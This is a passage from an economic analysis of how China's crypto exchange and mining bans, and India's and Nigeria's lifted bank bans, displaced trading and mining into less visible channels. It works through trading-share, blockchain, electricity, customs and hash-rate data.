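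In January 2017, with money leaving the country and the yuan under pressure, the PBOC sent inspectors to the three largest exchanges. Rhodium Group's *Decoding Cryptocurrency in China* reports that official guidance then prohibited zero-fee trading and lending to traders. In February, all three exchanges stopped customers from withdrawing bitcoin, although customers could still sell their coins and withdraw the yuan. Most platforms lifted the suspension in late May or early June.

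In September 2017, Chinese authorities began forcing crypto exchanges to close. On 4 September, seven agencies banned initial coin offerings, in which a business raises money by selling newly created tokens, and forbade trading platforms to exchange crypto for ordinary money. On 15 September, officials reportedly told Beijing's exchanges to stop registering customers and to announce a date for ending all trading. By July 2018, 88 exchanges and 85 coin-offering platforms had left the market, according to PBOC figures reported by Xinhua (2018).

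The closures initially seemed likely to spare over-the-counter (OTC) trades, which buyers and sellers arrange privately, usually through a broker. In *Here's Who China's Bitcoin Exchange Ban Reportedly Won't Affect*, Meyer (2017) pointed out that these trades are typically large, so the rule would mainly shut out ordinary users. But in early 2018, according to Kaiser and colleagues, the authorities also banned OTC sales, peer-to-peer (P2P) trading and foreign listings. Fortune (2018) reported that they also planned to block websites and apps that offered exchange-like services. According to crypto.news' *Chinese Yuan's Usage in Bitcoin Transactions Falls Dramatically After Regulatory Crackdown*, regulators worked with payment services such as Alipay to shut more than 3,000 accounts used for P2P trading.

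In 2021, when China also outlawed bitcoin mining, three financial industry associations barred financial institutions from crypto business, according to IFLR's *China's cryptocurrency regulations will propel similar regulations globally*. The law firm Han Kun (2026) explains that a circular from the PBOC and nine other bodies, dated 15 September, then prohibited all crypto business in China. On 6 February 2026, eight agencies replaced the circular with a notice that keeps most of its wording, according to Liao and Xia (2026) in *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the new notice also forbids people and companies abroad to supply crypto services in China. Both documents target business activities, while Algeria's law also punishes people for owning coins.

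### What Borri and Shakhnov measured

The best-known study of the 2017 restrictions is *Regulation Spillovers across Cryptocurrency Markets* (Borri and Shakhnov, 2020). Borri and Shakhnov collected daily bitcoin trading volumes from various exchanges for January 2014 to July 2018 and grouped them by the currency traders paid in. They date their "China shock" from 3 January 2017, before any exchange had to close, because the authorities' attitude had already changed.

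Borri (2025) writes in *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* that trading in yuan fell from about 90% of the world total to less than 10% within a few days, and was close to zero by early 2018. At the same time, trading volumes and relative bitcoin prices rose in Korean won, Japanese yen and US dollars, and on Chinese P2P platforms. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022) puts the increase in trading at more than 25% for the won and 20% for the yen.

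The increases in Korea and Japan were large for those countries but small compared with what China lost. Suppose 90 of every 100 units of trading were in yuan, and trading in every other currency rose by 25%. The other currencies would gain 2.5 units, while yuan trading would lose about 89. Less than 3% of the lost trading would have moved to other currencies, even assuming that none of their growth was due to the soaring price of bitcoin that year.

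Press coverage gave a different impression because it reported market shares. In early 2017, Finance Magnates' *Global Bitcoin Trading Map is Redrawn as Chinese Volumes Drop* put the yuan's share at under 30%, down from 98%, and the yen's at over 30%. It concluded that Japanese exchanges had picked up most of the share that Chinese exchanges lost. This is true of shares, but it implies that very little trade moved. If the yen had started with 0.9% of world trading, and every currency except the yuan had then grown by a fifth, the yen's share would have jumped to about 31% because the total had shrunk so much.

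### Free trades and the size of the fall

Until early 2017, the big Chinese exchanges charged no trading fees, so a program could buy and sell the same coins all day for free. Rhodium Group says that such automated trading inflated volumes. Kaiser and colleagues explain that the exchanges also gave customers a reason to do this by charging lower withdrawal fees to those who traded more. They cite estimates that China's real share of the market at the end of 2016 was between 50% and 85%, rather than the recorded 98%.

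The estimated fall in Chinese trading depends heavily on China's real share beforehand. If trading outside China is held constant at 100 units, a 98% share means that Chinese exchanges were recording 4,900 units, and a 20% share, roughly what they had in February 2017, means 25 units, a recorded fall of 99.5%. If the real initial share was 85%, genuine trading fell from 567 units to 25, or by 96%. If it was 50%, the fall was from 100 units to 25, or 75%.

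Fake trades also make displacement look smaller, because they inflate the loss in the denominator. The earlier calculation for foreign currencies gave a rate of 3%, but the rate would be about 5% if the real share before the shock was 85%, and 29% if it was 50%. The 29% rate is probably too high, because Quartz reported that Japanese platforms were also adopting free trading in 2017, so some of the growth in yen trading may have been fake.

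The timing of the shift in trading matters as much as its size. Most of the figures below come from Rhodium Group. The September figure is from Fortune (2017), which cites the data company CryptoCompare, and the last is from the PBOC.

| Date | Chinese or yuan share of recorded bitcoin trading | Position of the exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to January 2017 | 98% | Open, with free trading |
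| February 2017 | Below 20% | Open, but bitcoin withdrawals suspended |
| March 2017 | 15% | Same |
| April 2017 | 18% | Same |
| May and June 2017 | About 20% | Withdrawals resuming |
| Early September 2017 | About 18% | About to close |
| July 2018 | Below 1% | Closed |

About four-fifths of the fall, from over 90% to under 1%, happened while the exchanges were open and legal. An order to charge fees and a temporary halt to withdrawals had removed most of the recorded trading before the closures. The PBOC attributes the whole fall to measures taken since September 2017, but the closures can explain only the drop from 18%, which was about 95% of what remained.

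The PBOC has also given inconsistent figures for China's share of trading after the closures. It reported a share below 1% in July 2018. Two months later it reported less than 5%, according to Caixin Global's *China's Central Bank Warns of New Crypto Risks* (2018). It gave a figure of 10% in another note, according to FX Empire. The July figure is for trading in yuan. The others may be attempts to count Chinese traders using any currency, which would be a better measure of the ban's effect.

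### How much moved to peer-to-peer platforms

Borri and Shakhnov report in their abstract a large increase in trading on Chinese P2P platforms, but a large percentage increase in a small market may not be much money. In early 2017, Quartz found that LocalBitcoins accounted for about 6% of all yuan trading, or 1.5 of the 25 units on the scale used above. The exchanges had lost between 75 and 542 units of genuine trade, so even if all of LocalBitcoins' trade was new, it had replaced between 0.3% and 2% of the loss.

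Quartz pointed out that LocalBitcoins was only part of the market. People who met on the site could later trade directly, and an unknown amount of trade took place in chatrooms on WeChat, China's main messaging app. For half of the lost trade to have moved to private channels, those channels together would have had to be between 25 and 180 times as large as LocalBitcoins. A multiple of 25 is conceivable, particularly if big over-the-counter brokers are included, but 180 seems very unlikely so soon after the restrictions began.

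A second surge came in September, when the exchanges were closing. Quartz reported that yuan trading on LocalBitcoins had tripled since August. Bitcoin was about 15% cheaper than at the start of the month, so a higher price does not explain the rise. Sellers on the site were asking about 20% more than the price on the big exchanges. Some of that gap may reflect unusually low prices on the exchanges, where customers were hurrying to sell, but LocalBitcoins buyers still had to pay it. The extra cost would probably deter a casual speculator, but it might not deter someone who needed to get savings out of the country.

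### Brokers, stablecoins and offshore exchanges

Trading through brokers was growing before the exchanges closed. In the spring of 2017, Rhodium Group noticed that some trading on Chinese platforms had shifted to over-the-counter deals in larger amounts. After the closures, stablecoins let traders combine a private broker with an exchange abroad.

Suppose a man in Shanghai wants to trade bitcoin in 2019. He finds a broker in a chat group and sends her yuan through a payment app. She sends Tether, a dollar stablecoin, to his wallet. He connects to an offshore exchange through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises his location, and uses the Tether to buy bitcoin there. To cash out, he reverses these steps. The payment app has a record of yuan going from one person to another, and the exchange has a record of a customer trading bitcoin for Tether, but neither has a record of anyone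 trading bitcoin for yuan.

He could trade this way every day without adding to the yuan's share of bitcoin trading. The share the PBOC reported in July 2018 is therefore good evidence that exchanges had stopped taking yuan, but weak evidence that people in China had stopped trading. Several large Chinese exchanges had moved to Singapore, Japan and Hong Kong and continued to operate. The government would have had little reason to plan a block on foreign platforms if nobody in China was using them. Borri, too, attributes part of the rise in trading in other currencies to Chinese investors who used VPNs, which many already had to reach Google and Facebook.

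The broker is the weak point in this arrangement because she needs an account that can receive yuan from many strangers. Regulators shut 3,000 such accounts in 2018. Chinese payment companies are well placed to find them because they have records of both sides of each payment, but like Nigeria's banks, they have difficulty telling a crypto dealer from a busy shopkeeper.

### Blockchain evidence on money leaving China

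The government worried, among other things, that people were using bitcoin to get around the annual limit of $50,000 per person on buying foreign currency. In *Capital Flight*, Hu, Lee and Putniņš (2020) looked for this in blockchain transfers from September 2011 to February 2018. They first grouped addresses by owner, assuming that addresses which pay jointly in one transaction belong to the same person. They then matched addresses to known exchanges and classed a user as moving capital abroad on any day when that user was a net buyer from Chinese exchanges and a net seller to foreign ones.

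They found $4.6 billion of such trades, or 28% of the net flows they could trace through Chinese exchanges. Including cases where one person bought the coins in China and another sold them abroad added $1.5 billion. These amounts were large for bitcoin at the time but small compared with Chinese capital flight. They cite an estimate that false invoices for imports and exports moved $201 billion in 2014 alone.

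These totals could be too low, because the list of exchange addresses was incomplete. Transfers to and from the listed addresses came to 12% of the volume that the exchanges reported. But even with a complete list, the share would be well below 100%, because most trades on an exchange never reach the blockchain and many of the reported trades were fake. Multiplying the $4.6 billion by eight would therefore overcorrect for the missing addresses.

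Hu and colleagues find almost no capital flight after March 2017. They attribute this partly to the expected closure of the exchanges. The halt to bitcoin withdrawals must also have mattered, since customers could not send coins abroad without first taking them off the exchange. The restrictions therefore seem to have closed this route. But the method only detects money that starts at a Chinese exchange, so it would miss someone who bought coins from a broker and sold them in Seoul. After September 2017, buying from a broker and selling abroad was the main way left to move money out of China using bitcoin.

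### The market in 2025 and 2026

The most recent estimate comes from Chainalysis, which found that people in mainland China were moving $104 billion in stablecoins directly between themselves (International Business Times, *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms*, 2026). As in Nigeria, Chainalysis has to infer which wallets belong to people in the country. When Reuters reported on a separate Chainalysis study, a spokesperson declined to detail the company's methods (Insurance Journal, 2026). The company says on its website that it uses machine learning and forensic experts to link blockchain records to real-world activity. Outsiders therefore cannot check the margin of error, which could be wide because crypto users in China have good reason to hide their location.

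The evidence also doesn't fully support the headline's word "pushed." People in many countries without a ban now pay each other in stablecoins, which barely existed when China closed its exchanges. Some of the $104 billion would have moved between private wallets even without the ban. The total may also count the same tokens several times as they move between wallets.

If the estimate covers a year, as Chainalysis's figure for Nigeria did, it comes to about $75 per person in China, compared with about $270 in Nigeria in 2022–23. The comparison is rough, because the Nigerian figure includes all kinds of crypto and Nigerians had a collapsing currency to escape. But Chinese incomes are several times higher, and China once dominated world crypto trading, so its figure would probably be much higher if the ban had done little.

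This record could mean that China ended a mass market, or that it left a smaller one that is much harder to supervise. The two readings are compatible up to a point, and which matters more depends on how large the hidden market is relative to the regulated market China would otherwise have. The table treats the whole $104 billion as one year's displaced activity, so its rates are upper bounds. The last column gives the break-even point from the harm formula introduced earlier.

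| Regulated activity China would have had without the ban, per year | Displacement rate | The ban reduces total harm if hidden activity is less than |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 52% | 1.9 times as harmful |
| $500 billion | 21% | 4.8 times as harmful |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 9.6 times as harmful |

If people in China used crypto as much per head as Nigerians did, they would receive about $380 billion a year, and the displacement rate would be 27%. The first reading is right only if hidden activity is a small fraction of what a legal market would carry, and on these numbers it probably is. For the second reading to be right, the hidden market would have to be several times larger than Chainalysis estimates, or hidden activity would have to do several times as much harm.

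Some evidence points to greater harm. Chainalysis identified nearly 1,800 wallets that Chinese-language money-laundering networks used to process $16.1 billion in 2025, although these networks need not be in China or serve Chinese customers. Chinese authorities are still adding rules against criminal uses. *China calls for tougher crackdown on crypto bribes, corruption* (2026) reports that the Communist Party called in October 2026 for action against officials who take bribes in crypto. From January 2027, banks will also have to monitor the use of crypto in cross-border gambling, according to EconoTimes (2026).

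The ban also prevented some harm. The PBOC said in 2018 that the ban had spared the country the bubble of late 2017. Bitcoin lost 41% of its value in the six weeks or so after its December peak (Gerlach, Demos and Sornette, 2018, *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018*). Without the closures, many Chinese beginners would probably have bought near the top. But those who had to sell in September, at around $4,000 a coin, missed a gain, since the price after the crash was still more than twice that.

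Some ordinary savers were also still in the market. In June 2025, according to a timeline published by Caixin Global (2026), a platform called DGCX allegedly used Tether to defraud about two million investors of 13 billion yuan. That averages 6,500 yuan each, or less than $1,000, so most victims were presumably small investors, not wealthy people moving capital abroad. Many may never have traded crypto before, but they could still buy it, or something sold to them as crypto, nearly eight years after the exchanges closed.

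## How China's mining ban moved and hid the machines

China left bitcoin miners alone when it closed its exchanges in 2017, and in early 2021 nearly half of the world's mining still took place there. That summer the authorities ordered miners to stop. The most widely used data showed no mining in China in July or August, then 22% of the world total in September. Some miners had shipped their machines abroad, and others had stayed and disguised their location. Because mining needs machines and electricity, researchers can check the industry's own data against customs and power records, which is rarely possible for trading.

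### Machines, electricity and a pool

A mining machine makes random guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle. The first miner to find a valid answer wins the new coins. There is no shortcut, so a miner's chance of winning depends on how many guesses their machines make per second. Nearly all bitcoin miners use application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips that do little besides this calculation. The industry measures the network's hash rate, the total number of guesses per second, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second.

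A single machine might wait years to win, so miners join pools, which combine the guesses of many machines and split the winnings according to how much each contributed. The ten largest pools had about 95% of bitcoin's hash rate in January 2025, according to Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues (2026) in *What Drives Crypto Mining*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. A miner needs machines, a steady supply of electricity and an internet connection to a pool.

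The 2021 ban worked mainly by restricting miners' electricity. The major producers of mining machines, all in mainland China, continued to make and export them.

CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) explains that the network adjusts the difficulty of the mining puzzle roughly every two weeks so that new coins appear at a steady pace. If many miners leave, those who remain share the same number of coins. The hash rate fell by 38% after the Chinese ban, enough to raise each remaining machine's coin earnings by about 60%. Miners who defied the ban earned more because others had obeyed it. Mining also became more profitable abroad, so it would probably have grown there even if no machine had left China.

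### Orders to cut off the power

On 21 May 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to crack down on bitcoin mining. Nearly 90% of Chinese mining took place in four energy-rich provinces, and *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) lists the orders that followed there. Inner Mongolia announced eight measures against miners on 25 May. On 9 June, Xinjiang officials ordered mines at industrial plants to close, and on 12 June Yunnan said it would cut off miners' power. On 18 June, Sichuan told local electricity companies to stop supplying mining projects immediately. One region had also opened a platform where the public could report mines, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021).

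In September, a national notice prohibited new mining projects and made compliance part of how Beijing assesses local governments on saving energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). This gave local officials a reason to enforce the ban against mines whose electricity payments they might otherwise have welcomed. As Liao and Xia point out, the February 2026 notice keeps the ban on new mines and still calls for officials to find and close existing ones. Regulators evidently believe that some mines are still operating undetected.

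### The Cambridge data

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated where Bitcoin miners were located between September 2019 and January 2022. It used totals by location from the mining pools BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry, based on the internet addresses from which miners connected. The four pools covered about 37% of the network, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The estimates depend on the assumptions that the pools' customers were typical of all miners and that internet addresses revealed where the machines were.

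By this measure, China's share fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the ban. It was 34.3% in June and zero in July and August, then rose to 22.3% in September. In January 2022 it was 21.11%, compared with 37.84% for the United States and 13.22% for Kazakhstan.

Shares can mislead here, as they did for the exchanges, so the table converts them into approximate hash rates. The later columns use the Cambridge researchers' published country figures. The first two are calculated back from the August total, using the 38% fall and the 20% recovery by August that Rauchs reported in *Geographic shift* (2021).

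| EH/s, rounded | Before the ban | Low point, about 1 July 2021 | August 2021 | September 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 160 | 100 | 121 | 137 | 188 |
| Apparently in China | 74 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Apparently elsewhere | 86 | 100 | 121 | 106 | 148 |

Mining that appeared to be outside China fell by about 15 EH/s between August and September, while 30 EH/s appeared inside China. Miners abroad had little reason to shut down that month, and those in Kazakhstan were still expanding. Most likely, at least half of the "returning" machines had already been running in China in August with foreign internet addresses. The share is probably higher, because real growth abroad would have offset part of the fall.

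Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) also doubts that the return was real, arguing that miners could not have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. More probably, many had kept mining after the ban and used VPNs or other proxy services to appear to be abroad. In August, the data placed a combined 9% of the world's mining in Ireland and Germany, although the researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

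Chinese miners may have reappeared in September because distant proxies slow the connection, and a miner whose answer arrives late can lose the reward. The Cambridge researchers think that miners came to rely on proxies inside China, which hide a miner's building but still show that it is in China. CoinDesk suggests that miners stopped hiding once the crackdown seemed less frightening, but this explanation may be weaker because the national notice against mining also came out in September.

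### Switched off, moved or hidden

Most Chinese machines went offline at first. The network lost about 60 EH/s, and China had 74 EH/s before the ban. Unless miners elsewhere were also shutting down, no more than 14 EH/s can have been running secretly in China at the low point around the beginning of July, which means at least four-fifths of the country's capacity was off or in transit.

By January 2022, about 40 EH/s was running in China despite the ban, a little over half the earlier level. Some of it may have come from new machines, so this is an upper limit on how many of the original ones had restarted, though miners still using foreign proxies would add to the total. The January figure is also less reliable than the earlier ones because ViaBTC stopped supplying data in November.

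This estimate of the displacement rate assumes that all mining before the ban was monitored, since it was legal, and that all later mining was hidden. If China had kept 46% of the network, it would have had about 86 EH/s in January 2022. But its share had been falling by about 1.5 percentage points a month since 2019. At that pace, it would have reached 32% by January without a ban, or about 60 EH/s. Dividing the 40 EH/s of hidden mining by these two figures gives a displacement rate of 46% to 66%. This rate excludes machines that went abroad. Both calculations also assume that the ban did not change the size of the world network.

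About 34 EH/s of China's earlier capacity was still missing in January. Mining elsewhere had grown by 62 EH/s since before the ban, enough to account for all of the missing capacity, but much of that growth must have come from new machines. The United States gained roughly 44 EH/s and Kazakhstan about 12 EH/s. American mining was already growing quickly before the ban, from 4.1% of the network in September 2019 to 16.8% in April 2021.

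Electricity records provide a separate estimate. George and colleagues compared power use in the four mining provinces with that in the rest of China, before and after May 2021. They found that the ban reduced consumption in the mining provinces by 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, or 0.59% of China's total. The result held when they controlled for Covid lockdowns and for official warnings to provinces that were missing their energy targets.

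However, the estimate amounts to a continuous 6.4 gigawatts, which seems too large to be bitcoin mining alone. If only 34 EH/s had gone, each trillion guesses would have used about 190 joules, more than twice what the IMF paper assumes for the least efficient class of machine. Even if all 74 EH/s had gone for good, the figure would be 87 joules, still slightly above that class. Cooling and the mining of other coins, which the ban also covered, would account for some of the difference. The pool data may also overstate how much mining restarted, or something else may have reduced power use in those provinces. With only four of them in the comparison, an unrelated change in one could greatly affect the estimate.

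Sichuan was the only one of the four provinces where electricity consumption didn't fall. George and colleagues suggest that miners there continued in secret, using hydropower from small dams that regulators could not see. That would explain the flat figure only if the official statistics included power from those dams. Otherwise, recorded consumption should have fallen. Perhaps the miners stayed on the grid but were recorded as another kind of user, or other users consumed the electricity the miners no longer used.

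In the five main American mining states, electricity use rose by about 2,100 gigawatt-hours a month compared with other states. George and colleagues conclude that relocation offset 31% of China's reduction in electricity use and 37% of its reduction in fossil-fuel power generation. The 31% is based on a Chinese reduction of 6,768 gigawatt-hours a month, estimated in a joint analysis of both countries. Their separate estimate for China, 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, gives an offset of 44%.

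These percentages cover only the United States, so they may understate the worldwide offset. They may also overstate the effect of the ban, because bitcoin's high price in 2021 would have attracted miners to Texas and Georgia anyway. If 31–44% of the missing 34 EH/s went to the United States, about 10 to 15 EH/s moved there. The remaining 19 to 24 EH/s would have been in Kazakhstan and other countries, in storage or scrapped, and no available data show how much went to each.

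China had presented the ban as a way to save energy and reduce emissions. Mining's move abroad undid part of that, because much of the extra electricity in the American mining states came from old coal plants, which ran 1.8 hours a day longer after the ban. George and colleagues find that old coal plants in other states were cutting back at the time.

### What customs records show

A miner can fake an internet address more easily than the destination of a shipping container, so Komaromi and colleagues tracked exports of mining machines from mainland China and Hong Kong between January 2018 and August 2023. They used two customs codes that cover ASICs and some other computers. About 32% of the mainland's exports under these codes went to Hong Kong, where there is little evidence of mining, so they left those shipments out and counted Hong Kong's re-exports instead.

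For each country, they estimated the trend in imports and looked for the month when imports began to exceed it by the most. This method reduces the influence of ordinary computers, since a country that always buys many of them shows no surge. Their import figures correlate well with the Cambridge estimates, which suggests that proxies did not badly distort the Cambridge map for most countries.

The paper does not test the effect of bans and leaves this to future research. It finds that higher bitcoin prices, cheap electricity and cool weather were associated with larger surges in imports. The bitcoin price roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2021, and so did the price of the machines needed to mine a coin. Worldwide market conditions alone predict a rise of 0.75 in the paper's index of excess imports, compared with an actual rise of 0.76 in the median country.

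That near-perfect match does not necessarily mean that the ban had little to do with the boom in machine imports. The ban happened during the boom, so an analysis of worldwide conditions cannot easily separate their effects. The statistical analysis covers 45 countries but leaves out Kazakhstan, Russia and Iran. Kazakhstan and Russia, along with the United States, had the largest increases in their share of mining after the ban.

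George and colleagues used customs data to test the ban's effect and found that American imports of mining machines rose 58% compared with similar products. This figure probably overstates the ban's effect, because the price of mining machines was rising quickly and would have pushed up the value of imports without any ban. They also found that Chinese exports of mining equipment to countries with established mining industries rose 30%, relative to exports of similar products and to exports to other countries. This result is more convincing because the comparison removes worldwide price changes, though miners in those countries may also have been quicker to respond to a boom.

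American imports of mining machines peaked several months after the ban. George and colleagues take the delay as a sign that growing American demand was drawing in machines, and that Chinese miners were not just getting rid of idle ones. It is not possible to tell from either study how many of the machines were second-hand. Customs data don't include machines that Chinese factories sell to Chinese miners, so the IMF method cannot measure hidden mining in China.

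### China's share in 2026

The Cambridge map stopped in January 2022. The most recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining services company Luxor. In *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, Philpot (2026) estimates that China had 12.2% of the network's computing power in the third quarter of 2026, behind the United States at 36.7% and Russia at 17.2%. China's computing power was about 115 EH/s, down from 125 EH/s a year earlier. Philpot attributes the fall to enforcement in Xinjiang.

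China's hash rate had risen in between. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of the world total at 14.1%, or 145 EH/s, in the last quarter of 2025. China's hash rate has since fallen by about 21% and the world's by about 9%. A low bitcoin price was forcing miners in many countries to switch off old machines, but it would explain China's larger drop only if Chinese miners had older machines or more expensive power. Enforcement may well account for some of the difference.

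Reports in late 2025 described a comeback in Chinese mining. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) contrasts the 14% share with a slump to zero after the ban. But that zero understated actual mining, and China already had a 21% share in January 2022. Its share has therefore probably fallen since then, although the two sources use different methods.

The hash rate of China's hidden mining has nearly tripled since January 2022 and now exceeds the country's hash rate before the ban. The whole network has grown fivefold in the same period. Modern machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so Chinese miners don't necessarily use more power than they did in 2021.

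None of these figures is precise. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) combines pool data with data on trade in mining machines and the use of firmware, the software that controls them. Luxor sells firmware and trades machines, so it probably knows more about its customers than about people hiding from the police. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that CryptoQuant, another data company, estimated China's share at 15–20% in late 2025. It also reports that sales within China by Canaan, a large manufacturer of mining machines, rebounded sharply. Those sales are perhaps the best evidence that the hidden industry is real, because they do not depend on internet addresses.

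### Why mining can be scattered

Each mining machine guesses independently, whereas the chips that train a large AI model must constantly exchange data. A mining machine receives a small amount of data from the pool and sends back its results. A thousand machines in ten barns therefore make as many guesses as a thousand in one warehouse, and the pool pays for them in the same way. Mining companies often keep their machines in modified shipping containers, which they can move quickly.

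Suppose a mining machine makes 100 trillion guesses a second and uses 30 joules per trillion, a middling efficiency by the IMF paper's categories. It would draw 3 kilowatts continuously, about as much as an electric kettle. China's 115 EH/s would require 1.15 million of these machines. Together they would use about 0.3% of the electricity the country consumed before the ban, which would be very hard to notice in national statistics. A site with a thousand machines would draw 3 megawatts, which a small dam could supply without using the public grid.

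Scattering the machines raises costs, because an owner with ten sites needs ten power supplies and someone to look after each. George and colleagues say bitcoin mining is profitable only on an industrial scale. Small hidden mines can survive mainly where electricity is cheap enough to make up for the added costs. The Cambridge researchers found that underground miners relied on small, dispersed sites and off-grid power. Global Times' *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that by November 2021 the authorities were pursuing "family workshops" as well as industrial mines.

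Miners can also hide their machines among other computers. Some Chinese mining projects posed as cloud computing businesses or data centres, according to Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿*. Data centres use a lot of power day and night, so a high electricity bill does not reveal a mine. In June 2022, 上海市经济信息化委 (2022), Shanghai's economy and information technology commission, told the city's data centres to search their own premises for mining and sign a pledge not to take part. Those that broke the pledge would face higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

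## After the bank bans were lifted in India and Nigeria

India's ban on banking services for crypto exchanges ended in March 2020, and Nigeria's ended in December 2023. If the bans had kept people on P2P platforms, trading should have returned to the exchanges once the bans ended. In India much of it apparently did, until a new tax pushed trading abroad. Nigeria's experience is harder to interpret because the government reopened banks to licensed exchanges but then acted against the P2P markets that had grown under the ban.

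### Why India's Supreme Court struck down the ban

An industry association, several exchanges and a few individual traders asked the Supreme Court to overturn the Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) order. They argued that the RBI had no authority over crypto because it is not money, and that even if it did, the order was out of proportion to the risks. They lost on authority. As Dewan and Naik explain in *Let’s Trade Crypto*, the judges held that the RBI could deal with anything that functions as money in some circumstances, even if it is not legal tender. (Dewan was one of the lawyers on the winning side.)

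The challengers won on proportionality. Under a common version of this test, a measure may limit a right only if its aim is important enough to justify the limit, it serves that aim, no milder measure would do, and its likely benefit outweighs the harm to the people affected. The right at stake was the constitutional right to carry on a trade. Ramasubramanian wrote that the RBI had to show "at least some semblance of any damage suffered by its regulated entities". The RBI had shown none, having found no harm to any bank in at least five years of watching the exchanges. It also maintained throughout that crypto was legal, while cutting the exchanges off from the banks they needed to operate.

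Ramasubramanian cited a government committee's 2018 draft bill, which would have allowed trading on recognised exchanges, as evidence that a milder measure was available. The committee had warned that a ban might make it harder for police and regulators to track and stop illegal activity. Within a year, the committee recommended banning crypto, including owning it. The government had adopted neither proposal by the time of the judgment.

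Displacement played little part in the Court's decision. The judges asked whether banks had suffered, not how much trading had moved or whether it had become more dangerous. The RBI itself described P2P trading to the Court, to rebut a claim that its order forced people to deal in cash. It pointed out that buyers were paying by bank transfer, although its own order seemed to forbid that.

The RBI also told the Court that, despite its warnings, 5 million Indians had been trading 1 billion rupees' worth of crypto a day, or about $15 million. That is three times the Zebpay volume used earlier to estimate displacement in India. If the RBI's figure is right, trade on WazirX and Paxful in the autumn of 2018 had replaced only about 2% of what the ban removed. However, the RBI's figure may come from the boom at the start of that year.

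Banks sometimes went further than the order required, and this kind of caution can continue after a ban is lifted. One company in the case had about 120 million rupees ($1.6 million) in an account at Central Bank of India, which is a commercial bank despite its name. When the company tried to close the account, the bank would not hand over the money. The RBI said it had never told the bank to freeze the money, and the Court ordered the RBI to get it released with interest.

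### Trading returns to the exchanges

By January 2022, Indian exchanges were handling about $4.7 billion a month, according to *Virtual Digital Asset Tax Architecture in India* (Gautam, 2022), a report for the Esya Centre, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi. That was about ten times the rate the RBI had described. Bitcoin's price was four or five times what it had been in the spring of 2018, so the number of coins traded had perhaps doubled. Zebpay, which had closed its exchange in 2018, again ran one of the country's three largest.

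P2P trading seems to have become relatively unimportant in India. *Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source on the Indian Virtual Digital Asset Market* (Gautam, 2023) reproduces India's positions in Chainalysis's ranking of countries by crypto use. India ranked second overall but 72nd for P2P trading in 2021, and fourth overall but 82nd for P2P in 2022. Indians who could use an exchange apparently preferred to. In 2023 India rose to fifth place for P2P trading. It had no bank ban that year, so a rise in P2P trading is not in itself evidence of a ban's effect. A country's rank can also improve because trading falls elsewhere, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 77 places.

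The return to monitored venues was only partial. In January 2022, the three largest Indian exchanges received almost the same number of visits from India as three big foreign ones, Binance, Coinbase and Kraken, none of which had operations in India.

### A 1% deduction on every sale

On 1 February 2022 the Indian government announced two taxes on crypto. From 1 April, traders owed 30% of any gain and could not deduct losses on other trades. From 1 July, 1% of the price of each sale above 10,000 rupees (about $125) went to the tax office, normally withheld by the exchange. The tax office counts this money towards the seller's income tax and refunds any excess, though the refund can take almost 18 months. The government wanted to make trading easier to trace and to discourage speculation.

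The 1% deduction matters little to someone who sells once a year, but it is ruinous for someone who trades the same money repeatedly. Each sale leaves 99% of the money to trade with, so after 69 sales the tax office holds half of it. Market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell all day for a tiny profit on each trade, suffer most. Gautam and Sharma (2024), in *Taxes and Takedowns*, describe one that buys and sells with its entire capital 100 times a month and earns 0.1% each time. They calculate that the deduction would lock up 90% of its capital in the first month. This is too high, because they apply the 1% to the original capital every time rather than to what remains. The correct figure is about 60%, rising to 93% after three months, which would still put the firm out of business.

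Trading in India fell immediately after a new tax took effect. McGregor (2022), in *A new tax in the world’s largest crypto market has derailed trading*, reported on 5 July that volume since the start of the month was down 68% at WazirX, 83% at CoinDCX and 16% at ZebPay, but up 7% at Koinbazar, a smaller exchange. These figures cover only a few days, including a weekend.

When market makers leave, trading becomes more expensive for everyone else. Gautam and Sharma found that the average gap between buying and selling prices was about 1.9% on three Indian exchanges and 0.09% on nine foreign ones. An occasional investor who barely noticed the deduction would still lose almost 2% by buying and then selling in India, so they also had a reason to leave.

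A study by NALSAR, an Indian law university, found that trading volume on domestic exchanges fell by 97% and the number of active users by 81% between February 2022 and January 2024. Avinash D. gives these figures in *2026 India Crypto Offshore Trading Statistics*, published by KoinX, which sells crypto tax software. They imply that average volume per active user fell by 84%, as one would expect from a charge that falls mostly on frequent traders. The fall in volume therefore greatly overstates how many people left.

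### Separating the tax from the crash

Crypto prices collapsed in 2022, so trading would have fallen even without a tax. In his 2022 report, Gautam compares Indian exchanges, which lost 97.1% of their volume between January and October, with foreign ones, which lost 36.3%. He attributes the difference of 60.8 percentage points to conditions in India. Subtracting the percentages understates the gap, because Indian exchanges would have handled about $3 billion in October if they had lost only 36.3%, and they actually handled $138 million, or 95% less.

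Gautam and Sharma's later figures give a different picture. The table sets typical volume in the weeks before the announcement at 100.

| Period | Change in India | Nine foreign exchanges | Three Indian exchanges | Indian relative to foreign |
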